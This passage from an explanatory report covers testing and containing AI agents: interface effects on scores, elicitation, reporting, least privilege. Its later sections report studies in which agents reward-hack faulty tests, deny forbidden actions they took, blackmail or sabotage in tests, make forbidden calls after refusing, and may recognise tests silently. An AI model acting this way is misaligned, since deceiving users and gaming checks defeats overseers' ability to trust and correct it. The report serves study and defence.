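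A stricter version of the harness experiment could distinguish between the two accounts. Researchers could vary the instructions, results, memory and procedure during training but keep the tool names fixed, then test the model on tools with meaningless names. If it outperformed a model trained for just as long in a single, equally demanding harness, it would have learned something about reading interfaces beyond what its training examples covered.

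## What should tests of agents do differently?

Varied training reduces an agent's dependence on one interface but does not eliminate it, so a test score still reflects the interface the tester chose. Each score applies to a particular combination of model, schema, harness and tasks. Yet *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) points out that public leaderboards for coding agents typically rank systems by model name and pass rate, and often include little information about the harness.

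### How one schema can change the verdict

Two hypothetical models each attempt the same tasks in the bottle shop, first with separate tools and then with those tools merged into one.

| Model | Separate tools | Merged tool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 52% | 67% |
| B | 70% | 68% | 69% |

Model A leads by 12 points with separate tools and trails by 16 with the merged tool. Their averages are nearly equal, but they don't describe either situation. A company that will send a share *p* of its work through merged tools can expect success rates, in percent, of 82 − 30*p* from Model A and 70 − 2*p* from Model B. These are equal when *p* = 12 ÷ 28, or about 0.43, so Model A is the better choice unless merged tools will handle more than about 43% of the work.

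Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes at least half of 100 simulated break-ins to computer networks. A model completes 35 of them with one schema and 65 with an equivalent schema. A tester who tried only the first schema would report 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 44%, and conclude that the model was well below the threshold. The interval accounts for the random selection of tasks, but not for the choice of schema. Adding more tasks with the first schema would make the tester more confident in the wrong conclusion. Averaging the two results would also be a mistake, because an attacker would use whichever schema worked.

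Changing an agent's interface can shift results by 30 points, as the tests of equivalent schemas showed, but many changes matter less. Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. The pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a larger study at Shandong University, with five models, three harnesses and nearly 500 coding tasks. Success rates with the most elaborate and simplest harnesses were equivalent to within five points, although the third harness did worse. These harnesses probably require much the same skills from a coding model, so switching between them is a smaller change than merging a schema.

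The Shandong researchers also ran the same setup twice, a control that any comparison of interfaces needs. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same setup also changed a median of 13%. A tester who runs each harness only once could easily mistake variation between runs for an effect of the harness.

Costs varied much more than success. They differed by up to a factor of three between harnesses in the Shandong study, and Golev found differences of up to 40 times in the tokens used per solved task. These differences can affect scores when a test has a token limit, because a harness that uses more tokens reaches the limit sooner. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the configuration of the computers running a test can alone shift scores by more than the few points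 that often separate the leading models.

### Testing for ordinary use

A company that wants an agent for its shop needs to know how often the agent will succeed there. It should test with its own schema and harness and with typical customer requests. If adding a sentence to the prompt would prevent some failures, the company should add it before the test and count every failure that remains.

The test should also include changes that the company expects, such as renaming its tools when it moves them to an MCP server, adding sixty more next year or installing a new version of the harness. Other changes are less useful to test. For example, an agent that fails only when tools have names like `fn_1748c5` is not a problem for a company that will never use such names. The company should look at the score for each likely change separately, because a good average can hide one change that leaves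 the agent hardly working.

Running each task several times also helps show whether the same requests keep failing. A 90% success rate could mean that the agent always fails the same tenth of requests, or that every request has a one in ten chance of failing. If the same requests always fail, a company using the agent can send them to a person, but if any request could fail, it might need to check all of the agent's work.

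### A cheap way to compare schemas

A company that is still designing its tools may have many possible schemas to choose from, and a full test of each would be expensive. Liu and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to rank schemas by how well a particular model does with them. They compared each cheap ranking with the one from all 2,748 tasks, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

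Here *n* is the number of schemas and *d* is the difference between a schema's positions in the two rankings. This version of the formula assumes no ties. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. With five schemas, swapping two neighbours in one ranking gives 1 − 6 × 2 ÷ 120, or 0.9. The table shows averages over nine models.

| Evidence for each schema | ρ |
|---|---|
| Probability the model assigns to the correct calls for 36 simple instructions | 0.52 |
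| How often the model follows the schema on 36 simple instructions | 0.57 |
| Success on 36 of the real tasks | 0.72 |
| Success on 100 of the real tasks | 0.81 |
| Success on 800 of the real tasks | 0.92 |

A program wrote the simple instructions from the schema, without using any of the tasks. They gave a poor ranking because a model may follow a procedure correctly once and still lose track of it during a longer task. The same number of real tasks gave a better ranking, so the number of instructions was not the problem.

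A sample of 100 tasks is less than 4% of the full set, so this saves a lot of testing. But with 100 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. That is precise enough to detect a schema that lowers the model's success rate by 30 points, but not to choose reliably between two schemas that differ by 3. The method worked least well for the newest models, whose scores on most schemas were close together. The company would also have to repeat the test for each model it considers, because a schema that suits one model can make another fail.

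Samples of 36 tasks also worked well on the public benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.82 where the full ranking was stable. Part of this agreement is automatic, because some of the benchmarks have only about 100 tasks, so the sample includes a large share of them. The simple instructions became even less useful after training. After Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by RL on seven schemas, the probability the model assigned to the correct calls had a correlation of −0.35 with its success, so this probability ranked the schemas partly in reverse. Isolated calls had also improved much more than success on real tasks, so a developer who checked the training only with isolated calls would have overestimated its benefit.

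### Testing for dangerous abilities

A safety test has to support a claim about what the model could do for anyone who gets hold of it. One success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that it didn't do it with that interface and that amount of effort. Gemma-4-12B failed with merged tools, and GPT-6 Astra scored lower on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness that discarded its reasoning, but both models proved more capable in a different setup.

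Testers therefore need to vary the interface and try to bring out the model's best performance (called elicitation). The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common methods, including writing prompts that break a task into parts, supplying tools such as a command line, picking the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticize each other's work. It says research shows that such methods can improve performance as much as increasing training compute five to twenty times. But it also says current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a tester can't assume that a harness that worked for last year's model will show what a new one can do.

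The institute also uses elicitation to represent attackers with different skills and resources, which helps testers decide how much assistance a safety test should allow. If a tool does part of the work, the model's success is weak evidence of what it could do alone. But if an attacker could write the same tool in an afternoon, the result shows what the attacker and the model could do together.

Elicitation can also lead testers to overestimate a model's capabilities. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* warns that this may happen if they wrongly treat some of the model's failures as spurious. For example, a badly formed call for the bottle swap may also name the wrong bottle, so the tester has to check what the agent was trying to do before excusing the failure.

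Choosing the best of many results also biases the reported score upward. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% with each of ten schemas, and a tester tries 100 different tasks with each one. The scores will differ by chance, and the highest will be about 58% on average. The tester can avoid this bias by choosing the schema on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, makes the same recommendation. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the UK and the US. The paper suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% of the rest for tuning, and the other 20% to 30% for the final test. These percentages are only a rule of thumb. They would leave a 100-task benchmark with about 25 tasks for the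 final test and a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Agent benchmarks are often this small, so testers may need to write more tasks before they can tune an interface and measure the result properly.

### When has a tester tried hard enough?

The difficulty is that elicitation has no natural end. Bai and colleagues got 243 harnesses from only three versions of five parts, and a tester could always write a fourth version. A tester could also let the agent work for longer. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, UK AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised success by about the same number of points. In symbols,

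*s*(*B*) ≈ *s*(*B*<sub>0</sub>) + *b* × log<sub>2</sub>(*B* ÷ *B*<sub>0</sub>),

where *s* is the success rate, *B* is the budget, *B*<sub>0</sub> is the starting budget and *b* is the gain from each doubling. An invented model that completes 30% of tasks with 2.5 million tokens and gains 5 points per doubling would reach 50% with 40 million. If the developer's safety threshold is 50%, the model is below it with the smaller budget and reaches it with the larger one.

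No finite set of failures proves that a model can't do something. But a safety decision can rest on a narrower claim, which testers can make precise by stating how much effort went into the test. They might report that no run scored above 40% after six weeks of an engineer's work, with eight interfaces and up to 50 million tokens per task. Others can check or extend this result, and it is evidence of what attackers with similar resources could do. It is weaker evidence of what a government with a hundred engineers could do.

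Testers can also check whether a larger token budget would improve an agent's results. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends reporting success as a curve over the token budget. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound on what the agent can do. About 8% of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with at least 10 million tokens. In a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million. By contrast, on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The institute is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", large enough that adding tokens no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. A flat curve still applies only to the interface tested, and a model might do better with the same number of tokens in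 another harness.

A developer can also leave a safety margin. If a 50% success rate would be dangerous, the developer could require safeguards at 30%, which would catch the model that completed 35 of the 100 break-ins. It could base the margin on how much earlier models improved between their first test and their best later result. But a margin wide enough for the most underestimated model will also restrict many harmless ones, and METR (2024) says its example protocol for testing dangerous autonomous abilities is meant to avoid being overly conservative. Margins based on old models may also be too narrow, because UK AISI found that newer models gain more from larger budgets.

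Comparing several harnesses also helps show how much ability remains hidden. If harnesses with quite different designs all produce similar low scores, a much better one is less likely to exist. If the scores are far apart, the tester should keep looking for a better harness. This only works if the harnesses don't share a weakness. On ARC-AGI-3, a tester who compared only harnesses that discarded the model's reasoning could have found similar scores and still badly underestimated GPT-6 Astra.

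A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. The international network warns about this, and adds that a model may recognize a test without saying so. Strange schemas might help a model recognize a test, since few real companies give their tools meaningless names. So at least some of the interfaces in a safety test should look like ones people really use.

### What official bodies and METR ask for

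The European Union's rules come closest to legally requiring elicitation. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and a voluntary code describes one way to comply. Developers can meet the same standards in other ways, and the European Commission can enforce the rules from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic (large-scale) risk.

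According to Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires companies that sign it to use elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and that matches both the abilities of potential attackers and the model's expected use. The first match roughly corresponds to testing for dangerous abilities, and the second to testing for ordinary use. Possible methods include adjusting the computing budget, harness, tools and prompts, and fine-tuning the model, but none of these necessarily involves more than one schema. A developer could put a lot of work into a single harness and still miss an ability that an equivalent set of tools would reveal.

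The international network's guidance leaves the problems specific to agent tests to other documents, but says that many of its practices apply to them. It says testers should always score different models' answers by the same criteria, but may vary the prompts and settings if they want to know each model's best performance. By the same reasoning, a test of dangerous abilities can give each model the schema that suits it best. The guidance builds on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on that draft until the end of March 2026.

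METR has had to keep changing its tests as models improve. It measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that by November, the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

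METR's November update added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that were more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task that required judgment, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. A long time horizon on software tasks with checkable answers may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model can do work that depends on judgment.

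A time horizon also depends on how many tokens the tester lets the model use. When UK AISI raised the budget on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the leading models' estimated horizon (at 80% success, not 50%) rose from about 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year's models was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. A government that tracked only results from the smaller budget would underestimate both what the best models can do and how quickly they are improving.

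### What an evaluation report should disclose

Golev wants reports to include token use, waiting times and a full description of the harness, and Liu and colleagues want results from several equivalent schemas. Along with the guidance on elicitation, this suggests a short list:

- whether the test predicts success in ordinary use or tries to find the limit of an ability
- the exact model version, its provider and its reasoning setting
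- the full schema and harness, including time limits, memory and how errors reach the model
- where the tasks came from, and which ones the testers used for tuning
- the score for every interface tried, with the number of runs and the margin of error
- the token budget, and whether success was still rising when it ran out
- the work spent on elicitation, including attempts that didn't help
- how many failures came from the form of a call, and whether the testers counted them

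## What does transfer imply for containing agents?

Tests show what an agent can do, but the people who run it also need ways to limit what it does. It is tempting to think that poor transfer already provides such a limit. The argument would go like this:

1. An agent is good only with tools that resemble the ones it trained on.
2. The tools that could do serious harm don't resemble them.
3. The agent will therefore fail with those tools, and keep failing.
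4. A failed attempt does no damage.

If all of this were true, an agent could do little harm outside familiar software.

### How strong a barrier is unfamiliarity?

An unfamiliar form lowers some models' success more than others'. Most of the older models that Liu and colleagues tested failed when they had to look up their tools first, but the newer Qwen3.5 models did not. The newer models still had weaknesses, but a company can't assume that next year's model will struggle where this year's did.

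Dangerous tools are often familiar to agents. Email, databases and terminal commands can do serious damage, and agents practise with them constantly. Even a factory with its own control software probably runs it on an ordinary operating system.

Failures with unfamiliar tools can also be easy to fix, sometimes with one sentence of instruction or some training on the new form. Anyone who can edit the prompt can add that sentence, and an agent that can read the documentation may not need it.

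Even a low success rate offers little protection if the agent can keep trying. Suppose it succeeds in 3% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and failures have no consequences. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 95%. Real attempts are seldom independent, so the true figure could be much lower, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

### What the environment will not execute

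A server that rejects forbidden requests is a more dependable limit. If the shop's server rejects changes to shipped orders, it makes no difference how well the agent writes the call.

The principle of least privilege is to give each user or program only the permissions its job requires. The shop's agent may need to change the current customer's unshipped orders, but it doesn't need to see other customers' addresses or issue refunds above €50. The server has to enforce these limits, because a limit that appears only in the prompt doesn't work if the agent fails to follow it.

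Isolated execution limits the damage that an agent's commands and code can do. The agent works in a separate environment, such as a virtual machine, with copies of the files it needs and no network access beyond what the task requires. If it deletes everything there, the company can discard the copies and start again.

Both methods can fail because administrators make mistakes with permissions, isolation software has flaws, and several permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. If the €50 limit applied to each refund separately, the agent could pay out €500 in ten refunds, so the server would have to keep a running total.

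In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested how six models behaved when a program blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. The models worked as agents in simulated workplaces, such as a drug company with patient records, and received requests designed to get around their safety training. The program reduced leaks of personal data for all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the study could have missed a drop of less than about 10 points.

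In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized that the user was trying to manipulate it but still requested four passwords and keys, reasoning that the access controls would decide whether to release them. The program blocked the calls, which would otherwise have succeeded.

### Command lines and new tools

If the shop's agent has only `get_order` and `change_order_item`, the list of tools shows roughly what it can do. Adding one more tool, `run_command`, which runs any command in a terminal, lets the agent do whatever the installed programs, stored passwords and network connections allow. Leaving `delete_order` off the list doesn't protect orders if a command can delete them from the database.

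Such an agent is limited by the permissions of the account it uses, so Alier Forment and colleagues had to withhold the `gh` credentials from agents that were supposed to use only GitHub's MCP server.

Adding a tool can also invalidate an earlier safety assessment. Suppose the shop tested an agent that could read customers' addresses but couldn't send messages. Once the shop adds an email tool, the agent could send those addresses to a stranger, which the earlier tests couldn't have covered. Each new tool can combine with every existing one, so a twenty-first tool adds 20 pairs to the 190 that the first 20 tools make.

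Access to tools may also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests under different conditions. In one, the models could see relevant tools but were told to answer in ordinary conversation. In another, they were told to call the tools. The table shows the percentage of requests the models refused.

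| Model | No tools | Tools visible | Told to call a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97 | 79 | 54 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97 | 81 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94 | 55 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89 | 72 | 61 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73 | 64 | 45 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94 | 87 | 78 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95 | 86 | 67 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100 | 89 | 79 |

Refusals fell in all eight models as soon as the tools were visible. A prompt that encouraged tool use without providing any tools had little consistent effect. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the conditions were scored differently. Another model judged the answers given without tools, while a program looked for tool calls in the other two conditions.

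*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a larger change, with violation rates rising from zero without tools to as high as 85% with them. The first rate is zero partly because a model without tools can't carry out a forbidden action. But the models had also responded to the same prompts with refusals when they had no tools, so their behaviour did change.

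A company doesn't need to repeat every safety test when it adds a tool that converts dates, but it should when a new tool can run code or send data elsewhere. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) recommends evaluating the model, prompt and harness together.

### Mistakes in unfamiliar settings

Failed attempts can do damage as well. Liu and colleagues sorted failures into seven kinds. Four leave a visible sign, such as a rejected call or a long series of retries. In the other three, which leave no such sign, the agent does too little, does too much, or takes the right actions with the wrong values. In the shop, a rejected call doesn't change the order, but a valid call with the wrong item number sends the customer a green bottle.

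The schema affected how agents failed. With fully merged tools, agents typically got stuck after rejected calls. When they had to look up their tools first, they more often used wrong values without triggering an error. Qwen2.5-7B tended to take extra actions under almost every schema. An unfamiliar interface can therefore make an agent less capable of deliberate harm but more likely to cause accidental harm.

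Least privilege doesn't prevent this kind of accident, because the agent has permission to change the order. The shop could instead ask the customer to confirm the new item, or hold the change for an hour so that someone can reverse it.

### Do safe habits transfer as far as skills?

An agent might also bring its skills to a new setting without the caution it learned in the old one. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that caution is inherently harder to transfer than skill. They trained two versions of a small Llama model to imitate GPT-5.2 on tasks in a customer database. One version learned from GPT-5.2 working under safety rules, such as warning the user about an invalid email address, and the other from GPT-5.2 working without those rules.

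The two versions imitated their teachers about equally well on training tasks, with errors of 16.5 and 15.8. On new tasks, the error rose to 25.9 for the version with the safe teacher and to 16.9 for the other.

Slutzky and colleagues' explanation is that a small change in the task can require a large change in the safe response. A careless agent saves every email address it gets, while a careful one has to respond differently if the address lacks an @ sign. The Lipschitz constant measures how abruptly a function *f* can change:

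Lip(*f*) = largest possible value of (change in *f* ÷ change in its input)

Functions with a larger constant are generally harder to learn from examples. For a simple class of control problems, the researchers proved that

Lip(safe controller) ≥ *c* × Lip(unsafe controller),

where *c* depends on the system. It can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be less than 1, in which case the theorem doesn't show that the safe controller is harder to learn. In their simulations, however, the safe controller consistently had the larger constant.

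The database experiment is only indirect evidence about safety, because its error measures how far the model departed from its teacher. Some of the increase in error may come from harmless differences in a more complicated procedure.

### Refusing in words and in actions

Several studies have compared refusals in chat with behaviour in tool calls. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote matching requests for both settings in finance, healthcare, education and law. They then measured how often a model refused the chat version but made an unsafe call in the other:

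divergence = unsafe calls after a chat refusal ÷ all chat refusals

| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence | Divergence with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

A high refusal rate in chat did not reliably predict what a model would do with tools. The wording may explain part of the gap, since only the tool versions named particular tools.

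Cartagena and Teixeira found that a model can refuse a request and make the forbidden call in the same run. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs that ended in a safe refusal. In some of these runs, it may have looked up the data before deciding not to share it, but the lookup itself was forbidden.

A model can also appear safe because it rarely uses tools. Command R 7B has the lowest divergence in the table, but it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Cartagena and Teixeira found a similar pattern. Without a safety reminder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%. Training that makes such a model use tools more often could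 therefore make it more dangerous, even if the model became no more inclined to comply with harmful requests.

The models apparently still recognize harmful requests when they have tools. Rodríguez and colleagues could detect harmfulness from the models' internal activity with and without tools, but the signal had to be stronger before models with tools refused. This resembles the failures of expression in tool use.

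Gupta and colleagues restored an internal signal associated with refusal to its level in chat. In four of the five models, this prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from calling a tool at all. The weaker signal therefore only partly explains the unsafe calls.

### One bank and five harnesses

Compliance with ordinary rules can also depend on the harness. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four open-weight models in a simulated bank whose manual drew partly on EU law. Each model handled 156 cases in each of five harnesses.

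In the pipeline, software looked up the facts and the model returned its decision in one structured reply. In the tool loop, the model did its own lookups with the full manual in its prompt. The other three harnesses each changed this loop in one way. In the first, the agent had to search for the rules. In the second, it received 80 irrelevant entries of customer history. In the third, another copy of the model reviewed its actions and messages. The table shows how often the agents did everything required and nothing forbidden.

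| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Policy by search | Long memory | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next ranked first of the four models with the reviewer and last when it had to search for the rules. The harness made no detectable difference to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The evidence that harnesses affect models differently is only suggestive (*p* = 0.07), and the changes in ranking may be partly due to chance. Huyut notes that *Safety Under Scaffolding* attributed only 0.5% of the variation in safety scores to the harness, though that study tested answers to questions rather than actions.

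The reviewer reduced violations from 9.6% of cases to 6.4% without causing more wrongful refusals. But with or without it, agents got only 67% of cases right on the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan. The reviewer probably made the same errors in counting days as the agent. The bank's tools carried out every call, so a late withdrawal always went through. A few lines of code that counted the days could have blocked it in any harness.

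In 26% of the 287 cases with a violation, the agent also denied what it had done. Typically, it processed a late withdrawal and then told the customer it couldn't help because the deadline had passed. The customer's reply was scripted as if the agent had refused, which may have prompted some of these denials. Even so, an inspector who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

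### Can training make safe habits transfer?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of Claude 4's harmful behaviour in agent tests to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. The tests gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The table shows how different kinds of extra training affected Claude Sonnet 4.

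| Extra training | Harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples with better ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as many of the better examples | about 1% |
| Chats advising users about ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice chats were the least like the tests, since they contained no tool use and the users, rather than the model, faced the dilemmas. Yet they worked as well as a set of examples 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests, and produced better results on a broader assessment of behaviour. Like the boys in Judd's dart experiment, the model seems to have adapted better after learning the reasons. Adding unused tools and more varied system prompts to ordinary safety training also helped slightly, although the researchers didn't test the two changes separately.

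Kutasov and colleagues tested only Claude models. Anthropic has also found that simple chat training can improve behaviour in agent tasks if the model is first trained on a specification of its intended behaviour. Other results are mixed. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small experiment in which training on plain-text refusals reduced harmful tool calls, but Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmless calls. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a case in which training on human feedback corrected a model's behaviour in chat but not in agent tasks.

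Safe habits can survive further training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that tool-using agents kept 84% of their safety gains after later training to be more helpful. This result doesn't show whether the habits extend to new tools.

### Cheating learned from a teammate

Agents can also pick up unsafe habits without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, but 94% cheated after a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

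Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When the second problem came in the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on it, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model's parameters never changed, so the habit seems to have depended mostly on the text of the conversation.

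This was near transfer, because both problems were programming tasks with the same kind of trap. It doesn't show that an agent which cheats on code would also cheat a customer. The effect also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. In Cartagena and Teixeira's study, blocking forbidden calls also limited the damage without reducing the attempts. Starting each task in a fresh conversation would probably prevent most of the carry-over that Vaid found, but the agent would lose anything useful it had learned about its tools.
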